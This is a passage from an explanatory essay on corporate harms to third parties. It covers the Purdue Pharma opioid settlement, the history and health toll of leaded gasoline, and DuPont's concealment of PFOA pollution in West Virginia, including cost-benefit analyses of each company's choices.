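Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which halted the lawsuits against it. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy. Justice Neil Gorsuch later noted that they had taken about $11 billion out of the company. In 2021 a bankruptcy court approved a plan under which the family would pay $4.3 billion over nine years. In return, the family would get permanent protection from civil lawsuits over opioids, even from people who had not agreed to give up their claims. Eight states and the District of Columbia objected. They dropped their objections after the family raised its offer to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion, but the federal official who oversees bankruptcies still opposed the plan.

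On 27 June 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*, the Court held that the bankruptcy code does not authorise a reorganisation plan to discharge claims against someone who is not bankrupt "without the consent of affected claimants". Gorsuch wrote in the majority opinion that the plan would give the Sacklers a benefit the law usually reserves for bankrupt debtors. The family had not surrendered all its assets to the bankruptcy court, as a debtor normally must, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue*.

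The ruling protected each victim's right to refuse a deal, but very few victims wanted to refuse this one. Kavanaugh (2024) wrote in his dissent in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* that virtually all the victims and creditors supported the plan, including more than 100,000 individual victims. The only relevant objectors were one individual and a small group of Canadian creditors. Without the releases, he argued, the Sacklers would pay nothing into the estate, and each victim would have only a small chance of compensation.

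His prediction was too pessimistic. The states negotiated a new $7.4 billion settlement, which took effect on 1 May 2026. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* reports that the Sacklers must pay more under this settlement than under the earlier plan. The family paid over $1.5 billion that day and Purdue paid about $900 million, with further payments to follow. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026) states that the Sacklers may never again sell opioids in the United States, and that they and Purdue must publish more than 30 million documents. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over Purdue's factories and may not market opioids.

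States and local governments will receive most of the money. The settlement sets aside $865 million, about 12% of the total, for individual claimants. A Reuters review of court filings, cited by Finance News Network, found victims frustrated by the hurdles to payment. Victims may still have done better than under the old plan, but they had to wait almost two more years.

### Who chose, who knew and who could leave

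Patients chose to take a painkiller, but on the advice of doctors whom Purdue had misled about the danger. People who took diverted pills made their own choice, usually with even less information. Both groups could stop fairly easily at first, but with great difficulty once they were dependent. Opioids helped many patients and remain an important treatment for severe pain, so taking them all off the market could not be the answer.

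The newborns and bereaved children did not choose the risk, could not have understood a warning and had no way to escape. A child might have benefited a little from a parent's pain relief, but hardly enough to make up for losing the parent. Taxpayers got some benefit from effective pain treatment, but they had no say in how Purdue sold its drugs and paid much of the cost.

Most of the people who died had taken opioids themselves. The harm from OxyContin's launch was concentrated in the United States, though Purdue had creditors in Canada too. It reached the next generation mainly through the families of people who used the drugs.

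## Leaded gasoline: a risk placed on everyone who breathed the air

Unlike opioids, which people took as individual pills, the lead that companies added to gasoline came out of exhaust pipes, so people breathed it whether or not they owned a car.

The additive was tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops engine knock. A piston compresses fuel and air before a spark ignites them. More compression gets more work out of each gallon, but it also made ordinary gasoline of the 1920s burn too fast, which caused the knock. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock for about a penny. *ETHYL*, a history of the product (Kovarik, 2005), reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make three cents a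 gallon, or about $36 million a year.

### Warnings before the first sale

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. As Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), a senior official at the service wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year. He preferred to get the data from industry.

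Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, then asked DuPont, the chemical company that would make the additive, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied in December that the companies had given the question "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923.

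GM and DuPont realised that nobody would trust a safety study they ran themselves, so GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM obtained the right to see manuscripts before publication for "comment and criticism". By August, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. That month the new company had the wording changed to "comment, criticism, and approval", which let it veto publication of the bureau's findings.

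The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" even in their letters to each other, in case a newspaper got hold of one. The companies sold the product to drivers as "Ethyl", and a 1927 advertisement in *Life* magazine listed its benefits for racing cars, buses and aeroplanes without mentioning lead.

### The deaths at Bayway

In late October 1924, men who made tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Some snatched at insects that weren't there, and some became so violent that they ended up in straitjackets. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard".

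Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill among the plant's 49 workers. Kovarik counts seven dead and 33 in hospital, but he also writes that five men died in one week, so his total may include later deaths. Men had already died at GM's site in Dayton and at a DuPont plant in southern New Jersey. In May 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated 11 to 15 deaths across all the plants, while Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19. Death counts from the time would not have included Joseph Leslie, a Bayway worker who spent the next 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while most of his family believed he was dead.

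Midgley told the press that the workers had ignored instructions. To show that the liquid was harmless in small doses, he poured some over his hands and dried them on a handkerchief. About a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

The deaths showed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it but, as the companies correctly pointed out, not that burning a few grams in each gallon would hurt anyone on the street. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded gasoline anyway. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its findings and called the danger of lead building up in streets "seemingly remote". Its tests were poorly suited to finding out what years of dust would do. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, noted that the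 bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust accumulate.

### The Surgeon General's conference

Cumming summoned industry, labour and public health experts to Washington on 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's transcript, *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), records that he began by admitting that no federal law would let his service act against the additive even if it proved harmful. Henderson remarked that such a law would exist if gasoline were a food.

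Frank Howard, who represented Ethyl, gave the fullest defence. "Our continued development of motor fuels is essential in our civilization," he told the conference. The president had recently set up a committee to conserve petroleum, and the additive might let a car travel 50% further on a gallon, or even twice as far. Howard called it an "apparent gift of God". He thought that giving it up because of fears would be a blunder, and that only proof of harm should stop it.

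Grace Burnham, who directed a labour group called the Workers' Health Bureau, replied that it was no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned. A. L. Berres of the American Federation of Labor said his members cared more about keeping the knock out of human beings than out of motors.

Howard was probably right that a more efficient fuel would benefit the country. But he weighed the gains to everyone against the danger to a few, a way of reasoning that George Fletcher later criticised for being hard on third parties. Drivers and the companies would get most of the benefit, while a traffic policeman or a child on a busy street would get much less and would breathe the exhaust without compensation.

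Howard also claimed that Ethyl had a "100 per cent record" in normal use. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, agreed that if the fuel were dangerous, some poisonings should have appeared in more than two years of sales. Rosner and Markowitz later found letters showing that Hayhurst was working as a consultant for the company while he advised its critics.

Henderson replied to Hayhurst that he doubted one good physician in a thousand would recognise a mild case of lead poisoning. Hatters in Danbury, Connecticut, had worked with mercury until their hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water, and their own doctors had not recognised the poisoning. Burnham added that the companies had reported medical examinations of only 30 men, out of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 who handled the fuel.

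Henderson also tried to estimate how much lead people would breathe. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, so he used it as a tracer. Exhaust from leaded gasoline would contain about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. Street air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and a man breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours:

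5,000 litres of air ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 litres of carbon monoxide

0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.6 milligrams of lead

Henderson rounded this to half a milligram a day, an upper estimate because it assumed that all the lead left the engine. One expert thought that a milligram a day would almost certainly poison a person. Henderson then asked industry representatives if they would approve of putting a milligram of lead into every gallon of a city's water, which would give New Yorkers about the same dose. He added that many printers and house painters already carried nearly as much lead as their bodies could cope with. A little more from the street might make a painter ill, even if Ethyl could say that it wasn't responsible for the lead already in his bones.

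Hamilton thought the main problem was the number of people exposed. An employer might manage the danger inside one factory, she told the conference, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She had never seen a lead trade become entirely safe, even under a conscientious employer with medical supervision. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene was less worried, and expected street cleaners to flush the lead into the sewers and on to New York's rivers, where it would form "a very suitable deposit" at the bottom.

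The two sides disagreed most about the burden of proof. Burnham wanted sales to stop until someone had proved the product safe. Henderson similarly wrote in a private letter to the Bureau of Mines that companies should not introduce such a substance "until it is proved harmless". No study could meet that standard literally, since none can rule out every harm, but a long, independent study could have compared people who breathed the exhaust with people who didn't. The company had passed up a chance to start one. In March 1922 it had asked Henderson and other scientists to investigate. They agreed on condition that they could work freely, and the company dropped the idea.

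An early draft of the conference's resolution called for distribution to stop until a committee had reported. Ethyl had already suspended sales that month, and its representative objected to forcing the company to do what it was doing voluntarily. The delegates dropped the demand, praised the suspension as wise, and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, paid only from public funds, to report by January if possible.

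### What the companies knew about alternatives

Howard's case was much stronger if nothing else could stop engine knock. Midgley had told chemists that April that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" to prevent it. Hamilton disagreed, and during a break in the conference she told Kettering, GM's head of research, that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline. According to a colleague who was there, she also called him a murderer.

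Kovarik found plenty of evidence in the companies' papers that Hamilton was right about the alternatives. In 1922 Midgley had written in an engineering journal that alcohol and benzene were already known to reduce knock. In a memo that year he wrote that alcohol was "of course, the fuel of the future". A blend with 10–20% alcohol stopped knock as well as Ethyl did. Two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol in fuel. Four months after the conference, Howard told Kettering that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to Ethyl gasoline. Standard Oil's benzene blend was so popular around Washington and Baltimore that the company couldn't replace it.

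Kovarik is a fierce critic of the industry, but these are its executives' own words, and they are hard to reconcile with Midgley's claim. Kettering was more careful than Midgley. According to the transcript, he told the conference about benzene, alcohol, iodine and aniline, and said that some were too scarce or wouldn't work with most American fuel.

Alcohol would have been hard to supply in the amounts needed. Americans were using about 12 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so a 10–20% blend would have needed 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol, whereas leaded gasoline needed only a few grams of lead per gallon. Kovarik shows that the companies knew of alternatives. It is less clear that anyone could have supplied them to the whole country at a similar price in 1925. But the public could not weigh any extra cost against the danger of lead while the companies denied that alternatives existed.

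### The 1926 clearance

Cumming's committee had about seven months. Its investigators examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in two factories with serious lead dust | 61 |

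Only 134 of the men worked with leaded gasoline, which had been on sale for less than three years. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline, as long as it was properly regulated, and sales resumed.

The study couldn't have detected a harm that took ten years to appear. It also examined no children, so it couldn't have detected a harm that affected only them. The committee's estimate of lead in street air was also doubtful. It relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine and half of the rest went into the oil, leaving about 15% for the exhaust. Kovarik objects that the engine can't store lead forever. If the 70% eventually came out of the exhaust too, the true figure would be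 85%, more than five times as high.

The committee knew that its evidence was limited. It warned that years of wider use might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and it urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue the research, but that never happened. In 1928 Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, said that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies rather than the government.

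### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

For the next forty years, most research on lead and health came from Kehoe and scientists the industry supported. Kehoe held that people had always absorbed lead from food and water and that the body could get rid of it. He thought lead was harmless below a certain threshold and that the public was far below it. To find the threshold, he had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, and watched for symptoms. He set it at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

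This method would find the level of lead at which a doctor could see that someone was ill, but not detect that a child was learning to read a little more slowly because of it. Kehoe also had no comparison group without industrial lead in their bodies, so he could not tell how much lead was natural. He had a similar problem in 1925, when the untreated animals in one experiment absorbed so much lead from contaminated dust that he had to discard the results. At the conference he insisted that nothing similar could happen in the ordinary handling of gasoline.

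Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth when he found that stray lead from the air, his clothes and even his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he could see that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he reported that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times more lead than was natural. The levels of lead commonly found in people's bodies were not necessarily normal or safe.

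Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. They didn't, and Patterson's later work on Arctic ice and seabed sediments supported the paper's conclusions, but he lost his research funding and nearly lost his job.

Patterson had shown that the lead was unnatural, but he hadn't shown what it did to children. Herbert Needleman, an American psychiatrist, studied this in the 1970s. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, but teeth keep a longer record, so he and his colleagues collected lost teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. The children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social class and other differences. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing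 evidence of lower IQ at fairly low exposures to 1979, the year Needleman published his study and 56 years after Americans began burning leaded gasoline.

A study like this can't completely rule out that lead exposure coincided with some other disadvantage, but researchers in other countries found the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. Needleman faced two formal accusations of misconduct. The first came from a scientist who worked with the lead industry, and according to Kovarik, a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested the second. Both inquiries cleared him.

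### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* and the catalytic converter

The US government began removing lead from gasoline before Needleman's main results appeared. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in three other pollutants from car exhaust. GM thought the best way to achieve this was the catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases as they pass over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from the additive.

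In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce the average lead content of their gasoline from 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued. A panel of three federal judges sided with the company in 1974 and called the rules "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976 the full appeals court reversed the panel in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. It held that the law was precautionary, so the agency could act against a danger without first proving that anyone had been harmed.

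Henderson had wanted companies to prove a product safe before selling it. The court's ruling went a long way towards that, but it only let the government restrict a product that was already in nearly every filling station. The judges said that people had only recently begun to understand such dangers. None of the lawyers in the case knew about the arguments of the 1920s.

The catalytic converter probably did more than the health rules to bring unleaded gasoline to filling stations. From the mid-1970s, drivers of new cars had to buy unleaded gasoline or ruin the converter, an expensive part. But older cars could still burn leaded gasoline, which made up 40% of the gasoline sold in 1985. The EPA also limited the lead in that fuel, lowering the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon by January 1986. Congress's final ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. If converters had not needed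 unleaded fuel, the phase-out would very likely have been slower, even with the evidence of harm.

### How much harm it did

In the late 1970s, nearly every young child in the United States had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American health officials now follow up children with levels above 3.5, and the estimated preindustrial level is 0.016.

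The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). Americans alive in 2015 had lost an estimated 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each. About 170 million of them had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as small children.

A national health survey had tested the blood of 11,616 children aged one to five between 1976 and 2016. For earlier years the researchers had to infer blood levels from gasoline sales. They divided children into seven bands of blood lead and, using data from 1976 to 1993, fitted an equation for each band. The one for the lowest band is:

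P = 0.87 − (7.94 × 10⁻⁶)L + (1.77 × 10⁻¹¹)L²

Here P is the proportion of children below 5 micrograms and L is the country's consumption of leaded gasoline that year. They then entered the consumption figures for 1940 to 1975, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier studies had linked to that much lead, and added the results.

The total includes lead from every source, such as paint and pipes, but *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes all of it to gasoline in its introduction, as other later papers have. By the equation, 13% of children would still be above 5 micrograms without any leaded gasoline, because P is 0.87 when L is zero. Lead paint and lead solder in food cans were also disappearing during the years the researchers used to fit the equations, so the equations may attribute some of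 the lead from those sources to gasoline. On the other hand, the total leaves out everyone born before 1940, everyone who had died by 2015 and everyone outside the United States.

An average loss of 2.6 IQ points is too small to notice in any one person. But people born between 1966 and 1970, near the peak of leaded gasoline use, lost an estimated 5.9 points on average. Over 7% of children born from 1966 to 1975 had more than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, with an estimated loss of 7.4 points. A loss of that size would lower a score of 75 to below 70, into the range for intellectual disability.

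Blood lead fell as leaded gasoline disappeared, which is good evidence that the gasoline was a major source. The average for American children under six dropped from 16.5 micrograms in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. In Shanghai, which began its phase-out in 1997, *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the proportion of children with blood lead above 10 micrograms fell from 57.8% to 25.7% in a single year. There was no comparison city, but slower changes, such as replacing old paint, could hardly have caused such a fast drop.

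Lost IQ is only part of the harm. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, links lead to heart disease, stroke and kidney disease in adults, and estimates that leaded gasoline caused millions of premature deaths worldwide. That number is less certain than the blood measurements, because most people who die of a heart attack have several other risk factors. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024) reports that McFarland's team later used its method to estimate the effect on Americans' mental health. That estimate therefore shares many of the same weaknesses.

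### Leaded gasoline abroad

By the 1970s and 1980s, virtually every country was adding lead to gasoline. Rich countries mostly stopped first. The United States had removed nearly all of it by 1986, and most of Europe had banned it by 2000. China banned it that year. In 2001, representatives of 25 sub-Saharan African countries agreed on a plan to phase it out. Iraq and Jordan were still using it when Kovarik wrote in 2005.

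The cost of switching to unleaded gasoline doesn't easily justify the delay. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings would be more than ten times the cost, and refiners had well-tested substitutes for lead. But a country had to pay its refiners to change, while the savings would come years later and go mostly to people who were then children. Governments agreed to phase out lead in gasoline at a world summit in South Africa in 2002, according to *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after Midgley's letter to Cumming.

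The American ban of 1996 covered only road vehicles, so small aeroplanes could go on burning leaded fuel. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* calls for action on leaded aviation fuel, partly because the first few micrograms of lead in the blood seem to do the most damage. It cites a study in which children's IQ fell by 7.4 points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms, but by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. If that is right, even small amounts of lead from an airfield could harm the families who live nearby.

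Lead is an element, so it doesn't break down. Some of the lead that vehicles emitted decades ago is still in city soil, where children get it on their hands and swallow it. A child born this year can take in lead from gasoline burned before her parents were born.

### The people who breathed the exhaust

Motorists chose to buy gasoline, and they got more power and better mileage from it. But within a few years nearly all gasoline contained lead, so drivers who objected had few alternatives. Drivers and their children also breathed the exhaust from other cars.

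Pedestrians and people who lived beside busy roads had not chosen to breathe lead. They gained a little from cheaper deliveries and better buses, but nobody had asked them whether this was worth the exposure, and few of them knew about it. Newspapers covered the deaths of 1924 for months, but the government cleared leaded gasoline and told the public that there was no good reason to worry. By the 1970s even the lawyers had forgotten the dispute. A family with enough money could move away from a main road but would still breathe the city's air, and children could do nothing to avoid the exposure themselves.

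People harmed by leaded gasoline would have found it very hard to get compensation. Rose Cipollone knew which cigarettes she had smoked, and her doctors could see the tumour. Someone who lost six IQ points as a toddler probably doesn't suspect that anything happened to her, and even if she did, she could not show what she would otherwise have scored or how much of the lead came from exhaust rather than household paint.

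## DuPont and PFAS: pollution of one valley and then of the world

Unlike people who had breathed leaded exhaust, those who lived near DuPont's Washington Works, a chemical plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia, could at least identify the polluter once they knew what to look for. The chemical in their tap water came from that one plant, and DuPont had kept records.

DuPont, which had also made tetraethyl lead, used perfluorooctanoic acid, known as PFOA or C8, to manufacture Teflon, the plastic that coats non-stick pans. One of its scientists had created Teflon by accident in the 1930s while experimenting with refrigerants, but early attempts to mass-produce it were dangerous and didn't work well. PFOA, a surfactant (a substance that lowers the tension between two surfaces), solved the problem by steadying the reaction that produces Teflon. It is one of the PFAS, and the bonds between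 its carbon and fluorine atoms are so strong that it withstands heat and does not break down in the environment.

Most of what outsiders know about the plant comes from documents that DuPont had to hand over in lawsuits. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of them to reconstruct the company's decisions. DuPont emitted PFOA from 1951 to 2013, and by 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it. DuPont piped some into the Ohio River, released some through smokestacks, and trucked some to unmarked landfills, from which it seeped into drinking wells.

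People who bought Teflon pans got something easy to clean and could have chosen cast iron instead, but people who lived near the plant got PFOA in their tap water whichever pans they owned. Shapira and Zingales contrast these neighbours with smokers, who presumably know that smoking is bad for them and do it anyway. The neighbours "did not know and certainly did not make an informed decision" to drink PFOA. The comparison is too generous to the tobacco companies, which worked hard to mislead people like Rose Cipollone, but it is right about the neighbours.

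### What DuPont learned

The documents show how the company's knowledge grew:

| Date | What DuPont learned about PFOA |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | It enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits |
| 1970 | It was highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed |
| 1978 | Workers at the plant had raised liver enzymes |
| 1979 | It damaged rats' eyes and killed dogs |
| 1981 | It could pass from a pregnant woman to her baby |
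| 1984 | It was in the tap water of nearby communities |
| 1988 | It caused cancer in animals |

By the end of the 1970s, the company also knew that PFOA persisted and built up in the body, so even small doses could add up.

In 1981, 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, told DuPont that the fetuses of rats exposed to the chemical had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont's scientists reviewed the rat study and thought it valid. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had eye and nostril defects.

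Two of the seven babies had defects, a rate of 29%, and DuPont's own guidelines for the monitoring suggested that 20% would be alarming. Seven births were too few to establish that PFOA caused the defects, but the result was a good reason to study more births and warn people in the meantime. DuPont moved women of childbearing age out of the unit that used PFOA, but it did not tell the authorities or the women who lived nearby about the defects.

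In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes, public fountains and other places in the area. The samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of nine business units met the company's chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff at headquarters. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but invest in cutting emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but worried about losing a very profitable business. They carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

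The memo summarising the meeting is some evidence in the executives' favour, because it recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents don't clearly show anyone consciously deciding to harm the neighbours. But they point out that the memo left out important facts about PFOA. It also included assurances about the workers' exposure but none about the neighbours'.

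DuPont could have reduced its uncertainty but chose not to. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued". DuPont also set itself a guideline of one part per billion for PFOA in the community, but when it measured higher levels around the plant, it told nobody outside the company and began work on revising the guideline. When 3M decided in the early 2000s to stop making PFOA, DuPont started making its own.

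### The Tennants' cattle

In the mid-1990s a farming family called the Tennants noticed that their cattle were dying after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Local regulators told them they weren't looking after the animals properly. Through a family connection, the Tennants found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He knew how such companies kept their files, and in tens of thousands of pages he spotted one passing reference to PFOA, a chemical the Tennants had never heard of. DuPont settled with the family in 2001 for an undisclosed sum.

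Bilott also sent the most important documents to the EPA, which had known very little about PFOA. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 effectively presumed that chemicals already on the market were safe. The EPA could not order tests of such a chemical without evidence of a substantial risk, and the manufacturer usually held that evidence. The law required companies to report it, but a company could decide that the risk it had found was not yet "substantial".

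The EPA accused DuPont of withholding information it had obtained as early as 1981. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, including a safer chemistry curriculum for local schools. EPA (2005) described the penalty as by far the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. In 1984 its managers had estimated that replacing PFOA would put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk, so the whole settlement equaled one to two months of that profit.

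### The class action and the C8 study

The Tennants could show a court their dead cattle, but most of their neighbours had only contaminated water and the possibility of falling ill later. The neighbours brought a class action, known as the Leach case, and their timing was lucky. Few states let people recover the cost of medical check-ups without first proving that they were ill, but in 1999 West Virginia's highest court had ruled in another case that people could do so if a company had negligently exposed them to a hazardous substance.

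DuPont settled for a reported $107 million and also agreed to finance medical monitoring and an independent study of PFOA's effects. In such cases, lawyers usually collect a large fee and send each class member a small payment. Bilott's team instead put $70 million towards research and offered residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions. Shapira and Zingales count about 65,000 participants, and Claims Journal (2012) refers to data from about 70,000 residents, both very large numbers for a study of one polluted area.

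The C8 Science Panel, a group of three scientists, had to decide which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a connection was more likely than not. No single study could answer this, the panel explained, so from late 2006 it ran a series of complementary ones. Some were cross-sectional, comparing PFOA levels in residents' blood with measures such as cholesterol and immune function at one point in time. Such studies can reveal a pattern across tens of thousands of people but can't show on their own whether the exposure came before the illness.

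By October 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to many others, including stroke, asthma, lupus, type 1 diabetes and multiple sclerosis.

Under the settlement, class members could not bring PFOA claims over any disease that the panel had not linked to the chemical, according to the West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*. Since the panel finished its work, scientists have reported that PFOA also impairs the immune system and reduces male fertility.

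About 3,500 people with one of the six conditions pursued their own claims. Juries in the first few trials awarded between $1.6 million and $12.5 million each. In February 2017, 33 years after it had found PFOA in the tap water, DuPont settled all the cases for $670.7 million, an average of about $190,000 per person before legal fees.

### Whether polluting paid

Shapira and Zingales used the 1984 memo to calculate whether the executives' choice made financial sense. They converted every amount to its 1984 value, because money due in thirty years is worth less than the same amount today, which can earn interest in the meantime.

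| Item | Value in 1984 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | about $1.1 billion | $100–200 million a year until 2013, growing by 4.2% a year and discounted at 17.1% |
| Incinerator to destroy the PFOA | $18.8 million | $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, discounted at 5.6% |
| Harm to residents' health | $369 million | 70,000 residents, six conditions, $3.6 million for each life lost |
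| Penalties DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million | Fines and settlements from 1997 to 2017, discounted at 9.8% |

DuPont could have kept its Teflon profits with the incinerator, so the size of those profits hardly matters. For society, the choice was between spending $18.8 million on the incinerator and suffering $369 million of harm.

Shapira and Zingales call their estimate of the harm extremely conservative, and it does leave out damage to the environment, every other disease and everyone beyond the six nearest water districts. But it applies a doubled risk of kidney cancer to all 70,000 residents, though some of them were much less exposed than others. It also assumes 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year, or about 4,000 by 2013, more than the number of people who sued over all six conditions combined. The true cost may therefore be lower, but it would have to be about twenty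 times lower for the incinerator to look like a bad investment for society.

DuPont's shareholders faced a different choice, because the company would pay only if someone caught it. For them, the incinerator was worth building if it cost less than the penalties multiplied by the probability, p, of having to pay them:

18.8 < p × 100, so p > 0.19

Polluting was more profitable if the executives put the chance of getting caught below 19%, though the exact threshold depends on some debatable inputs. The incinerator figure seems to assume that DuPont would run it forever. Stopping in 2013 would cut the cost to about $15 million and the threshold to about 15%. Shapira and Zingales value the study and medical monitoring at $350 million, but a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA* put the monitoring at no more than $235 million,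 which would raise the threshold to about 23%. The formula also leaves out any business that DuPont expected to lose from a scandal, and including it would lower the threshold.

Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind, or whether they thought in these terms. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont was caught only through a series of unlikely events. The Tennants happened to find Bilott. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia had just begun to allow claims for medical monitoring, and the lawyers spent their clients' money on research. Even if each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

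This argument is weak because it covers only one way of getting caught. A whistleblower or another lawyer might have exposed the company instead, so the total probability of exposure was higher. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA briefly offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late. It received about 11,000 reports, roughly four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that companies usually got away with saying nothing.

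The delay matters more than any of these details. DuPont paid over $1.1 billion in total, but most of it came in 2005 and 2017. At 9.8% interest, the 2017 settlement was worth very little in 1984:

$670 million ÷ 1.098³³ ≈ $31 million

Doubling that settlement would have lowered the threshold only from 19% to about 14%. A large penalty deters poorly when it comes after the people who made the decision have retired. By the time the news came out, most of DuPont's 1984 directors had retired or died, and the press rarely mentioned any of them in connection with PFOA.

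### PFAS in nearly everyone's blood

The harm near Washington Works was local enough for a court to draw a boundary around it, but PFOA spread much further. By 2005 scientists had found it in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested, and in polar bears near the North Pole. PFOA travels long distances through the air.

Washington Works was only one of many sources. Companies have mass-produced PFAS, a family of thousands of compounds, since the 1950s. PFAS are in food packaging, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam, medical devices, batteries and semiconductors. Factories from the Netherlands to Japan have released PFOA.

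A compound's half-life in the body, the time the body takes to get rid of half of it, is days for some PFAS and years for others. If a compound had a half-life of three years, a person who was never exposed again would still carry about a tenth of the original amount ten years later, since (1/2)^(10/3) ≈ 0.1. In practice exposure rarely stops, because PFOA stays in the water and soil, and people keep taking it in.

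DuPont stopped using PFOA at its West Virginia plant by 2013, replaced it with another PFAS called GenX, and handed the plant to a new company, Chemours, in 2015. In 2023 the EPA alleged that the plant had exceeded its permit limits for both GenX and PFOA on various dates between 2018 and 2023, years after it had stopped using PFOA.

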